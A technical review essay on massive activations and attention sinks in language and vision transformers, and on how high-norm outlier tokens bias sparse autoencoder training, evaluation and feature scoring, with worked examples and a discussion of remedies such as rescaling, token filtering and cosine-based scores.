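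In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute massive activations partly to the normalization before the feed-forward step. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token is unusually large in the coordinates with the largest gains, so normalization enlarges it more than other tokens, and the feed-forward step then amplifies it much further. This may be compatible with a single trigger coordinate, because a large gain can produce a large input value.

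In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) ask why massive activations last through so many layers. In three Llama models and one Qwen model, they found that the query, value and feed-forward input projections give unusually little weight to the massive coordinates, although each layer continues to add to them. Because the layers barely respond to these coordinates, they can't easily correct them. By their main measure, this underweighting was weakest for keys, which fits the sink mechanism because that mechanism needs keys that respond to the massive coordinates.

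During the training of a 1.28-billion-parameter model, this insensitivity appeared at 2,300 steps and the strong amplification at 4,500. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that the order alone doesn't prove cause. When they fixed the feed-forward input weights so that these stayed sensitive to every coordinate, the largest activation fell from 2,270 to 681 but remained massive. They also found that the amplifying directions of different massive coordinates were only slightly more alike than those of other coordinates, with median cosines of 0.53 and 0.46. This conflicts with the single shared direction in Llama 2 7B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that late layers subtract the massive values in Llama 2 and Qwen models, contrary to Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' claim that no later layer does.

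Massive activations do not cause the sink in every model. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, held the three largest coordinates at zero or at their median between all layers. In Llama-3-8B, the average attention to the BOS token fell from 0.675 to 0.049. In GPT-2 it barely changed (0.547 to 0.550), and in Pythia-410m it rose from 0.640 to 0.713. Prediction error rose sharply in all three models, so the coordinates matter in GPT-2 and Pythia for some reason other than the sink. Li attributes the difference to architecture, mainly that Llama uses RMSNorm and the other two use layer normalization. The test used only eight sequences, and three models are too few to isolate one design choice.

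### Design changes that remove them

Retraining a model with a different design gives clearer evidence than editing a finished one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one aspect of the design at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common sinks are among attention heads.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
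| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| One gate per head, computed from the current token | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One fixed gate per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
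| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

Normalizing each block's output limits how much the block can add to the residual stream. This shrinks the massive activations but leaves attention sinks almost as common as before. DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so one large coordinate can no longer shrink the others, and massive values serve little purpose. The model still forms sinks through some other mechanism.

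Training only on later positions has the opposite effect, producing fewer sinks and activations ten times as large. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help a model with short contexts, by letting a head ignore distant text. Together these results show that sinks can form without massive activations, and that a model can have massive activations with few sinks.

Gates that depend on the current token remove most of the massive activations and attention sinks. A gate multiplies a head's output by a factor between zero and one, so it can turn down a head whose output isn't useful, without a sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a similar reduction in the much smaller Pythia-410M, where gating lowered the peak token norm from 726.7 to 186.6. Smaller heads also remove most of both, but they clearly raise perplexity.

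Sun, Chen and colleagues had earlier tried giving a small GPT-2 model the bias directly, by adding a learned key and value to each head. The massive activations disappeared, perplexity stayed the same, and most attention went to the added key. When they fixed the added key and value at zero, which is equivalent to off-by-one softmax, the massive activations remained. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) cites a study in which off-by-one softmax did remove the sink.

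Models trained without massive activations perform well, but a model that has learned to rely on them can collapse when they are removed. Oh and colleagues zeroed the weights behind the five largest intermediate values in one feed-forward layer of Llama-3-8B, about 0.0005% of its parameters, and perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.75 to 105. However, *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites evidence that suppressing massive activations does little harm in some models. For dictionary learning, it is safer to leave the model unchanged and correct the copies of its activations that go to the autoencoder.

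### How far the comparison with vision transformers goes

Sun, Chen and colleagues also found massive activations in two vision transformers, the Large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, with fewer than four per image, again in fixed coordinates. The Large version of MAE, a model that learns by filling in hidden patches, had none. One of its coordinates was large on every token, which makes it an outlier dimension rather than a source of outlier tokens. In CLIP ViT-L, setting the two largest massive activations to zero at layer 13 lowered ImageNet accuracy substantially, but setting them to their means had almost no effect, as in the language models.

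Outlier tokens are much less predictable in vision transformers than in language models. In a language model, they can usually be found by position or by the character they represent, so leaving BOS tokens out of an autoencoder's training data takes one line of code. In CLIP and DINOv2, they are patches whose positions change from image to image, and they have to be found by their norms. Even in language models, position and attention can be unreliable guides. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when most layers use a form of attention that needs less compute, the token with the largest activation is less reliably the main attention sink.

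The explanation for the first token also doesn't carry over. Patches in a vision transformer can attend to all other patches, whereas the first token in a language model can attend only to itself. The feed-forward part of the explanation looks more promising, since Jiang and colleagues traced outlier patches in OpenCLIP and DINOv2 to a small set of feed-forward neurons. Researchers have shown why the first token of a text activates such neurons, but nobody has yet shown why a particular patch does.

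Researchers disagree about whether outlier patches are constant, which is the more important question for a dictionary. Sun, Chen and colleagues think massive activations in vision transformers are fixed biases. They extend this view to registers, having found that replacing every register in the largest DINOv2 model with its average over 10,000 images left ImageNet accuracy at 87.0%. Darcet and colleagues think outlier patches store information about the whole image.

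Both claims about the patches can be true. The test on CLIP replaced two numbers per image with their means but left the other coordinates of those patches unchanged, and these could still carry image information. The register test replaced whole vectors, but it measured only classification and provides no evidence about outlier patches in models without registers.

In the LLaMA2-7B example, normalization left the first token's other coordinates about a hundred times smaller than those of an ordinary token. The effect is weaker in DINOv2 ViT-g, where outlier patches have norms about ten times the usual. Even if a few coordinates account for all of the excess, normalization leaves the others only about ten times smaller, so more image-specific information can reach the next layer.

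In language models, an outlier token's norm affects the autoencoder far more than it affects the model, and the same should hold for dictionaries trained on vision transformers. Even a "constant" massive activation can vary enough to be a problem. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. The model can do without this variation, but an autoencoder that always returned the mean would have a mean squared error of about 19,900 on that coordinate alone, which is 22 times the squared norm of an ordinary token with a norm of 30.

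A few tokens with very large norms can determine the main directions in the data. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes how one token's norm can outweigh the rest of a text's activations and create a single dominant singular value. If 4,095 tokens have norm 30 and one has norm 3,044, that one accounts for about 72% of the total squared norm. Massive activations also occur in fixed coordinates in CLIP and DINOv2, so a dictionary trained on those models may have features that point mostly along these coordinates. Inspecting the largest entries of each decoder direction can reveal such features.

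After normalization, the first token of a text has nearly the same activation vector in every text, so a dictionary could represent it with one or two features, or leave it out, and lose little information. Outlier patches in images may not be this uniform, so this should be tested before treating them the same way. One could collect outliers from many images, normalize them, and measure the cosine similarity between outliers from different images. Values near 1 would support treating them as copies of one vector, but a large shared component can keep the cosine near 1 even when the remainder carries information about the image. One should therefore also subtract the average outlier and check whether a linear probe can still identify the image's class from the remainder.

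## How outlier tokens dominate the training loss, and which tokens to leave out

Even if every outlier patch were a copy of one vector, a dictionary that minimises squared error would have to learn that vector before almost anything else. Suppose that an autoencoder rebuilds a token $x$ with an error vector $\varepsilon$ times as long as $x$ itself. The token then adds

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 = \varepsilon^2\,\lVert x\rVert^2$$

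to the loss. At the same relative error, a token with ten times the norm adds a hundred times as much.

The gradient has the same bias. For a feature with direction $d$ and strength $z$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $d$ is $-2z(x-\hat{x})$. Both the strength and the error vector grow in proportion to the token's norm, so a token ten times as long contributes a gradient a hundred times as large. Adam, the usual optimizer for sparse autoencoders, adjusts the size of each step, but the long token still contributes most of the gradient used to compute that step.

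Take an invented image with 256 patches, of which 250 are ordinary, with norms of 50, and six are outliers, with norms of 500. These proportions are close to what Darcet and colleagues measured in DINOv2 ViT-g. The total squared norms of the two groups are

$$250 \times 50^2 = 625{,}000 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 6 \times 500^2 = 1{,}500{,}000,$$

so six patches supply about 71% of the total. If the relative error is 10% on every patch, the outliers add 15,000 to the loss and the ordinary patches add 6,250. Reducing the outliers' relative error from 10% to 8% saves 5,400, which is almost as much as rebuilding all 250 ordinary patches perfectly.

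More generally, if outliers make up a share $\pi$ of the tokens and their norms are $r$ times the ordinary norm, they supply

$$\frac{\pi r^2}{\pi r^2 + (1-\pi)}$$

of the total squared norm. At $r = 10$, they reach half the total when only one token in 101 is an outlier. At $r = 2$, the six patches would supply just 9%. A layer whose longest tokens are only about twice the median therefore hardly needs a correction to its loss.

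### A high FVE with poorly rebuilt patches

The fraction of variance explained inherits this weighting, so it can reward a dictionary that contains nothing about images. Suppose that all outliers in the invented example are the same vector and that the ordinary patches average to zero. The mean activation then has a norm of 11.7, and the variance is 8,164 per token. A dictionary with a single working feature, pointing along the outlier vector, can rebuild the six outliers perfectly and return zero for everything else. Its average error is 625,000/256, or 2,441, which gives

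$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{2{,}441}{8{,}164} \approx 0.70.$$

A dictionary that captures 80% of the squared norm of every ordinary patch but only 50% of the squared norm of the outliers has an FVE of 0.58, so a researcher who chose by FVE would pick the useless one-feature dictionary instead. If the one-feature dictionary gained enough features to capture half of the squared norm of each ordinary patch, its FVE would rise to 0.85, a respectable figure for a dictionary that misses half of the image content. Real outliers probably vary more than this and would need more than one feature, but the training loss would reward using features on them in the same way.

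The remedy is to compute FVE separately for ordinary and outlier patches, with each group measured against its own mean. Some releases for language models do part of this by leaving special tokens out of the evaluation. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), a collection of more than 400 autoencoders for the Gemma 2 language models, masked padding and the tokens that start and end a text before averaging its metrics. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) did the same for Gemma 3.

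Breaking the error down by position is less informative than breaking it down by norm. *CLIP-Scope?* describes eight autoencoders for different layers of a vision transformer, each trained on all 257 tokens of an image. Patches near the edge of the image were easier to reconstruct than those in the middle, which the post attributes to foreground objects carrying more information. But in DINOv2, outliers are also more common near the border. If a few features reconstruct outliers well, these tokens could contribute to the same pattern, and only a breakdown by norm would separate the two explanations.

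### How a sparsity penalty treats short and long tokens

A penalty on feature strengths adds a second bias against ordinary tokens. We can work out its size by first dividing every activation in the example by the root-mean-square norm, $\sqrt{2{,}125{,}000/256} \approx 91$, which gives ordinary patches a length of 0.55 and outliers a length of 5.5.

Now suppose that a token of length $a$ lies exactly along one feature of length 1. With an L1 penalty, the loss as a function of the feature's strength $z$ is

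$$\ell(z) = (a-z)^2 + \lambda z.$$

Setting the derivative $-2(a-z)+\lambda$ to zero gives $z = a - \lambda/2$, or $z = 0$ if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. The penalty subtracts the same amount whatever the token's length. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it subtracts 0.1, which is 18% of an ordinary patch's activation and 2% of an outlier's.

The gap matters more when a token needs several features, because the penalty subtracts 0.1 from each. If an ordinary patch consists of ten equally strong features at right angles to each other, each has a strength of 0.17 and loses 58% of it. In an outlier with the same structure, each feature loses 6%. If the ordinary patch had 31 such features, each would have a strength just below 0.1, and the penalty would set them all to zero. A researcher can lower $\lambda$ to keep these weak features, but the penalty then has almost no effect on the outliers.

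*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh et al., 2025), an open-source toolkit for vision models, uses L1 penalties for many of its autoencoders. For the patch tokens of CLIP-B/32, the coefficients are at most $3 \times 10^{-7}$ in 11 of 12 layers. Shrinkage must be negligible at such values, but so is sparsity. On average, about 760 to 1,010 features are active per patch, in a space of 768 dimensions. In the remaining layer, a coefficient of $10^{-4}$ reduced the average to 89 features, and the variance explained was 72% instead of 99%.

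Newer designs avoid the shrinkage. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the documentation for the SAELens training library, now labels the L1 design as legacy and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU. A JumpReLU autoencoder, the type used in both Gemma Scope releases, sets a score to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. Its penalty is $\lambda$ for each active feature, regardless of how strongly the feature is active.

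This penalty still favours long tokens. A feature of strength $a$, at right angles to the others, lowers the squared error by $a^2$, so using it reduces the total loss only if $a^2 > \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a feature has to account for at least 3.3% of an ordinary patch's squared norm, but only 0.033% of an outlier's. The outlier can therefore use many more features for fine detail. TopK removes this advantage by fixing the number of features per token, but its squared error is still weighted by norm in the same way.

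### Rescaling the activations

The corrections in common use change the norms, the selection of tokens, or both. The table shows their effect on the invented image.

| Treatment of the training data | Outliers' share of total squared norm |
| --- | --- |
| All patches at their original norms | 71% |
| All patches divided by one constant | 71% |
| One outlier patch in ten kept | 19% |
| Every patch rescaled to norm 1 | 2.3% |
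| Patches above twice the median norm left out | 0% |

Dividing all activations by one constant $c$ is the most widely documented form of normalization and does nothing about outliers. If the decoder's directions keep length 1, the loss on the rescaled data is

$$\left\lVert \frac{x}{c}-\frac{\hat{x}}{c}\right\rVert_2^2+\lambda\left\lVert\frac{z}{c}\right\rVert_1=\frac{1}{c^2}\Big(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda c\,\lVert z\rVert_1\Big).$$

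This is the original loss with a different penalty coefficient, multiplied by a constant. No token gains or loses weight relative to another.

The constant is meant to make settings comparable across layers. Norms can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so Lieberum and colleagues scaled activations to a mean squared norm of 1 to avoid needing new penalty coefficients for each layer. McDougall and colleagues kept this method. SAELens offers a similar option based on the average norm, following a recipe from Anthropic. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) reports that Anthropic's normalization made training more stable on the language model Gemma 1 2B.

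Outliers undermine this comparability. In a layer without them, scaling to a mean squared norm of 1 gives every patch in the example a length of 1, and an L1 coefficient of 0.2 removes 10% of each patch's activation. With six outliers in the layer, the same coefficient removes 18% from ordinary patches. Scaling by the average norm (60.5 in the example) would reduce this to 12%, and scaling by the median norm would keep it at 10%. The median is therefore the safer choice when outliers stay in the data.

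Dividing by $c$ loses no information, since multiplying by $c$ reverses it. After training a JumpReLU autoencoder, one can multiply its biases and thresholds by $c$ and leave the weight matrices unchanged. The autoencoder then accepts original activations, as the Gemma Scope releases do. Without this step, users of the dictionary have to divide new activations by $c$.

Rescaling each token to norm 1 gives every token equal weight in the loss, whatever its original norm. Gao and colleagues, working on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, subtracted the average of each token's coordinates and rescaled the token, both before encoding it and before computing the error. This may have mattered particularly in their set-up because their texts were only 64 tokens long. Massive activations usually occur at the first token of a text, and one token in 64 was a first token, compared with one in 1,024 for the longer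 texts in many other studies.

A dictionary trained on normalized tokens cannot represent their norms. A feature's strength then describes its share of the token rather than its absolute size, and rebuilding the original activation requires storing the norm and multiplying by it. When the norm is large, this multiplication turns a small relative error into a large absolute one. For example, a 10% error on an outlier with norm 500 has a length of 50, the same as a whole ordinary patch token. These errors are less serious than they appear because the model normalizes the token again before its next step.

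Per-token rescaling also makes a dictionary more robust to new data. A token with a norm of 5,000 is rescaled to length 1 like any other, so it causes problems only if its direction is unlike those in the training data. The drawback is that a token with a very small norm gets as much weight as the rest, even if its direction is mostly noise.

### Dropping special tokens

In language models, researchers usually leave out certain predefined tokens. Lieberum and colleagues collected no activations from padding or from the tokens that mark the start (BOS) and end of a text. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also leaves out BOS and padding tokens in its experiments on Gemma-2-2B.

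How well it works depends on the model. In *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) recorded which tokens exceeded a norm cutoff in the middle layers of six language models. They scaled the activations to an average norm of $\sqrt{d}$ and set the cutoffs at 50 for Qwen, 200 for Mistral and 300 for Gemma.

| Model | Share of tokens above the cutoff | BOS tokens among them | Other tokens among them |
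| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 0.05% | 100% | None |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 0.17% | 29% | Tokens in the first 10 positions |
| Gemma v1 2B | 0.19% | 100% | None |
| Gemma v1 2B, chat version | 0.19% | 100% | None |
| Mistral-7B | 0.19% | 63% | First newlines and paragraph symbols |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 0.22% | 53% | Newlines |

Dropping BOS tokens would remove every outlier in three of the models but leave 71% of them in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. In both model families where the base and chat versions differ, a larger share of the chat version's outliers are not BOS tokens. A filter that works on a base model therefore needs to be rechecked after fine-tuning.

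Dropping BOS tokens loses little information, since their activations hardly vary between texts. Chat models have other special tokens, such as the markers that open the user's turn, and leaving these out may lose more. Lieberum and colleagues left out the user prefix when they trained dictionaries on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, because the prefix tokens have much larger norms and are the same in every document. But Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, found that features tied to such markers can affect a chat model's answers. Strengthening these features moderately made answers more relevant, but strengthening them too much made answers repetitive. A dictionary trained without these tokens may lack such features.

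### When an autoencoder meets tokens it has not learned

Kissane and colleagues also give some idea of what happens when a dictionary is applied to tokens missing from its training data. They trained autoencoders on base models and tested them on the chat versions, and vice versa. On Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the autoencoders transferred well to most tokens but failed on those with outlier norms. These were less than 1% of the tokens, yet they greatly increased both the average squared error and the average number of active features.

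This is probably a mild version of the problem, because the autoencoders' training data apparently included outliers from the other version of the model. An autoencoder trained without outliers could do worse. An encoder's scores grow with the norm of its input, so an outlier can push many irrelevant features above thresholds that suit ordinary tokens.

A common way to test whether a dictionary has captured what the model uses is to replace a layer's activations with their reconstructions and run the rest of the model. In this test, the errors also spread to other tokens. Kissane and colleagues describe such cascading errors, which is consistent with massive activations acting as attention sinks. If the autoencoder reconstructs a sink badly, every later token that attends to it receives the wrong vector. A simple precaution is to keep the original activations at outlier positions and replace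 only the others.

Kissane and colleagues did not consider ignoring outliers an ideal solution, and they found an alternative that needs little additional training. They fine-tuned their base-model autoencoder for Mistral-7B on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, without removing outliers. It then matched the reconstruction quality of an autoencoder trained from scratch on 800 million tokens and used fewer features per token. They did not compare how interpretable the features were. McDougall and colleagues likewise made autoencoders for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by fine-tuning base-model autoencoders on conversations. It should be possible to train a vision dictionary on ordinary patches and then fine-tune it on all patches, although its features may drift towards the outliers if the loss still uses the activations' original norms.

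### Dropping patches by norm

In a vision transformer, the CLS and register tokens are as easy to leave out as BOS tokens, but leaving out outlier patches requires a cutoff on the norm. In the invented image, a cutoff of twice the median norm removes exactly the six outliers.

If outlier patches store information about the whole image, as Darcet and colleagues think, leaving out those six patches may weaken the features for that information or remove them from the dictionary. Maps that show where a feature fires in an image will also have gaps. Leaving the gaps visible is better than filling them with the dictionary's output, because the dictionary was not trained on those patches and a burst of strong features there would look like a finding about the background. The cutoff should therefore be published with the dictionary so that others can apply it to new images.

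A milder alternative is to train on only a sample of the outliers. Keeping one outlier patch in ten reduces their share of the squared norm from 71% to 19%, and keeping one in a hundred reduces it to 2.3%, the same as under per-token rescaling. The dictionary still trains on some outliers, so those it encounters later are not entirely unlike its training data. But it trains on fewer distinct outliers, and a feature that fires only on outliers will fire very rarely. Any outlier that enters a batch also still dominates that batch's gradient. Per-token rescaling gives outliers the same average influence with less noise and uses every example, so it is the better default unless the norms themselves matter to the research question.

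### Changing the mix of training data: FAST

Li and colleagues studied the opposite problem, an autoencoder trained on too few of the tokens it has to reconstruct. They worked on chat versions of Llama and Qwen models. They argue that releases such as Gemma Scope and Llama Scope follow a practice from language model training, joining unrelated documents and cutting the result into blocks of equal length. Tokens in one document can then attend to the previous one, which adds noise to their activations. Their method, Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training (FAST), instead runs each conversation through the model separately, with its chat markers.

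They compared FAST with block training on ordinary web text and on conversations, using 40.96 million tokens for each. Li and colleagues report errors as base-2 logarithms. Converted back, the mean squared errors on special tokens for an L1 autoencoder at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are:

| Training data | Reported value | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web text in blocks | 5.1985 | 36.7 |
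| Conversations in blocks | 1.5093 | 2.8 |
| Separate conversations (FAST) | 0.6468 | 1.6 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to conversations, which reduced the error about thirteenfold. Processing them separately reduced it by a further factor of 1.8. The JumpReLU autoencoders for the Qwen model show the same pattern, with factors of about 17 and 3.

For interpretability, by contrast, processing conversations separately made a larger difference than switching from web text to conversations. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rate features on a five-point scale, based on the contexts where they fired most strongly. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 7.0% of features from web text scored 4 or 5, compared with 10.2% from conversations in blocks and 21.1% from FAST, which processes each conversation separately.

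Li and colleagues credit this to removing unrelated context. They rule out FAST's longer maximum input length as an explanation. With both methods limited to 2,048 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, FAST's squared error was still about six times lower on special tokens and 1.5 times lower overall. When they put 512 random tokens before each conversation, the gradients became noisier early in training.

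Neither test rules out another explanation, that FAST changes how many outliers the autoencoder is trained on. Block training splits 40.96 million tokens into blocks of 2,048, which gives only 20,000 first tokens. FAST almost certainly gives more, because every conversation has its own first token and 96.6% of conversations are no longer than one block. First tokens have massive activations in Llama and Qwen models, so training on more of them could improve the reconstruction of special tokens even if unrelated context did no harm. The random prefix doesn't separate the two explanations, because it also moves the conversation away from the first position. A better test would keep conversations separate and vary the number of first tokens in the training data.

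A vision transformer processes each image separately, so activations from one image can't contaminate another, but the data mix should still matter. For example, a dictionary trained only on photographs with busy backgrounds may be trained on few outlier patches and handle them badly in images with a lot of sky.

### Separate dictionaries

Training a separate dictionary for each type of token lets each dictionary have its own scale, sparsity and origin. But features then no longer correspond across types, and each new token has to go to the right dictionary. No dictionary suits a type of token that was left out of training, such as registers in a newer version of the model.

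Joseph and colleagues released separate dictionaries for CLIP-B/32's CLS token, its patches, and all tokens together. For DINO-B, they released only the all-token version. The CLS and patch dictionaries differ in how many features they use, but the patch dictionary covers both ordinary and outlier patches, and none of the released versions selects patches by norm. Anyone using the patch dictionary on a layer with outliers can still measure their effect by running a few thousand images through the model and comparing the relative error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2/\lVert x\rVert^2$ on ordinary and high-norm patches. A much lower relative error on the high-norm patches would suggest that the dictionary has used part of its capacity on them.

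## How token norm decides which features fire, and scoring by direction

A token's norm also affects which features fire on it, because each feature's score depends on the norm multiplied by the cosine between the token and the feature's encoder row $w_i$. The cosine measures how well the token's direction matches the feature. In the invented image, with 250 ordinary patches of norm 50 and six outliers of norm 500, suppose every encoder row has length 1. A feature that matches an ordinary patch well, with a cosine of 0.8, scores 40, while a feature that barely matches an outlier, with a cosine of 0.1, scores 50. If only one more score can be kept, the outlier's score is kept despite the weaker match.

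### Competition for places

With $k = 32$, BatchTopK keeps 8,192 scores for the 256 patches. Suppose the activations have 768 coordinates and the dictionary has 6,144 features in random directions, as it does before training. The cosine between a patch and a feature then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$.

If the lowest score kept is 15, an ordinary patch needs a cosine of 0.3 to use a feature, which almost never happens by chance. An outlier needs only 0.03, and about 20% of all features exceed that by chance. Each outlier would use about 1,250 features, so the six outliers would take about 7,500 of the 8,192 places, leaving the ordinary patches about three features each instead of 32. Training reduces these chance matches because they add error to the reconstruction, but features useful only for ordinary patches are rarely selected early on, so they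 rarely receive a gradient.

Tokens no longer compete directly with each other under the fixed threshold that Bussmann and colleagues use after training. But outliers influenced that threshold, so an image without outliers will get fewer than 32 features per patch. A token with an extreme norm can also exceed the threshold on thousands of features at once.

TopK gives every patch 32 features whatever its norm. The norm multiplies all of a token's scores equally before the biases are added, so it can change their ranking only through the biases. Suppose feature A has a cosine of 0.3 with a patch and a bias of 0, while feature B has a cosine of 0.4 and a bias of −10. At norm 50, A ranks higher, with a score of 15 to B's 10. At norm 500 and the same direction, B ranks higher, with 190 to A's 150. The ranking also depends on the lengths of the encoder rows, and the strengths of the features that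 fire still grow with the token's norm.

### A score with an adjustable exponent

Naihin and Stambler changed the score itself, working on language models:

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\lVert x_c\rVert^{a}\cos(x_c,w_i)+b_{\text{enc},i}.$$

Here $x_c$ is the token after subtracting the autoencoder's origin, and every encoder row has length 1. The score depends only on direction when $a = 0$, and is the usual inner product times a constant when $a = 1$. Training sets $a$ and $b$. In one version all features share them, and in the other each feature has its own $b_i$ and its own exponent, made up of a shared base and an individual offset.

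To test whether Qwen3-8B ignores norm, one experiment swapped either the directions or the norms within random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 87 to 2,560 times as much as swapping norms, depending on the layer.

Pure cosine scoring fails because a cosine is at most 1, so the feature strengths are too small to rebuild vectors with norms in the hundreds. In an early test at layer 27, it reached an FVE of only 0.009, and adding a single learned multiplier raised this to 0.449. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) found a related limit in OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. The paper's cosine-scored autoencoder had no adjustable scale, and the average number of active features stayed between 16 and 183 at every setting tried.

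With the exponent free, training on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B settled at a shared value of 0.258. The individual exponents averaged 0.076, and none exceeded 0.5. For the invented image, a shared exponent of 0.26 gives

$$500^{0.26}\times 0.1 \approx 0.50 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 50^{0.26}\times 0.8 \approx 2.21,$$

leaving out the common factor $e^b$ and the biases. The good match on the ordinary patch now wins easily. An outlier's tenfold norm multiplies its scores by only 1.8, so a threshold that requires a cosine of 0.3 from an ordinary patch requires 0.165 from an outlier. That is 4.6 standard deviations above the average for an unrelated feature, and hardly any would pass by chance.

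The low exponents are weaker evidence against the inner product than they look, because these runs started at $a = 0$ and the exponents may not have finished rising. At layer 27, the average individual exponent rose from about 0.01 after 5 million tokens to 0.113 after 50 million and 0.362 after 500 million. Runs that started at $a = 1$ and fell to the same values would be stronger evidence.

### Results on Qwen3-8B

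The main comparison used 500 million tokens of web text, BatchTopK with $k = 80$ and dictionaries of 65,536 features, and varied only the score. To test how well single features capture concepts, Naihin and Stambler chose the feature that best predicts each concept in eight datasets and fitted a linear probe to that feature alone. The FVE and probing values in the table are averages over three training runs, and the other two rows come from one run each.

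| Measure | Inner product | Cosine, shared exponent | Cosine, individual exponents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FVE on all tokens | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Single-feature probing accuracy | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| FVE on the quarter of tokens with the highest norms | −184 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Features that a language model judged interpretable | 20.1% | 21.3% | 19.2% |

Overall reconstruction was the same, but probing accuracy rose by 14 to 15 percentage points. The largest gains were in identifying natural languages (from 0.644 to 0.992 with individual exponents) and programming languages (from 0.515 to 0.813). Without those two datasets, the gain was still 9.1 points. Sentiment was the exception, with accuracy falling from 0.915 to 0.880. Naihin and Stambler suggest that norm carries useful information about sentiment, but the version with a shared exponent scored 0.924, slightly above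 the inner product.

Naihin and Stambler paired features from the two dictionaries if they pointed in similar directions (a cosine above 0.7) and their strengths were correlated across tokens (at least 0.7). Only 8,661 features had a partner. For the other 55,789 active features of the standard dictionary, 86% of firings were on tokens in the top quarter by norm, compared with 57% for the unpaired features of the cosine dictionary. When both probes could use only the paired features, the accuracy gap shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0. Naihin and Stambler conclude that about 87% of the gain comes from features that the standard autoencoder never learns, because norm detectors fill its dictionary.

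They also removed the features that the probes had selected and measured the effect on the target concept and on everything else. With two features removed, the intended effect was 5.6 times the side effects for the standard dictionary and 8.4 times for the cosine dictionary. With 500 removed, the ratio fell to 1.4 for the standard dictionary and rose to 21.8 for the cosine dictionary. The intended effects were still similar (0.44 for the standard dictionary and 0.37 for the cosine dictionary), but the side effects were 0.30 and 0.017.

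Another possible explanation is that high-norm tokens dominate the loss and its gradients. Naihin and Stambler tested this by dividing each token's loss by its norm, or by the square of its norm, while still scoring features by inner product. In these runs of 50 million tokens, the two changes raised probing accuracy from 0.530 to 0.532 and 0.536, respectively, while cosine scoring reached 0.648. Correcting the loss therefore does not replace correcting the score. Cosine scoring does not correct the loss either, because the squared error is still computed at the tokens' original norms and outliers still dominate it.

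### Attention sinks and the FVE of −184

An overall FVE of 0.77 is hard to reconcile with an FVE of −184 on a quarter of the tokens. Naihin and Stambler explain in a footnote that they calculated the −184 by dividing the error by the variance within that quarter, which is small compared with the variance of all tokens. Judging by the numbers, this is probably not the whole explanation.

An FVE of −184 means the mean squared error in the top quarter is 185 times the variance within that quarter. The quarter therefore adds $185/4 \approx 46$ times its variance to the overall error. An overall FVE of 0.77 means the error is 23% of the total variance, so the total variance must be at least $46/0.23 \approx 200$ times the variance within the top quarter.

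But these tokens are the farthest from the autoencoder's origin, and the total variance can't exceed their average squared distance from that origin. The variance within the group could be 200 times smaller than the total only if the group's mean vector accounted for at least 99.5% of that squared distance. A quarter of all the tokens in ordinary web text would then be almost copies of one vector. Even then, the overall FVE would be about −17 or lower, because the standard autoencoder rebuilt these tokens at 9.5 times their norm. The error on that quarter of the tokens is therefore at least 8.5 times their norm, and the squared error at least 72 times their squared norm. The two figures probably come from different sets of tokens, with the most extreme ones missing from the overall figure.

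Naihin and Stambler never mention attention sinks, but their appendix strongly suggests that the unpaired standard features fire on them. The tokens on which these features fired had an average norm of 9,689, or 48 times that of the average token. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the same layer of the same model and found that 0.82% of tokens had norms more than five times the median. The same 0.82% also exceeded 20 times the median, so a wide gap separates ordinary tokens from extreme ones, and an average of 48 has to come largely from the extreme group. Delisle and Tan's texts were at most 128 tokens long, so 0.82% is roughly one token per text, as expected if the extreme tokens are mainly first tokens, the usual attention sinks.

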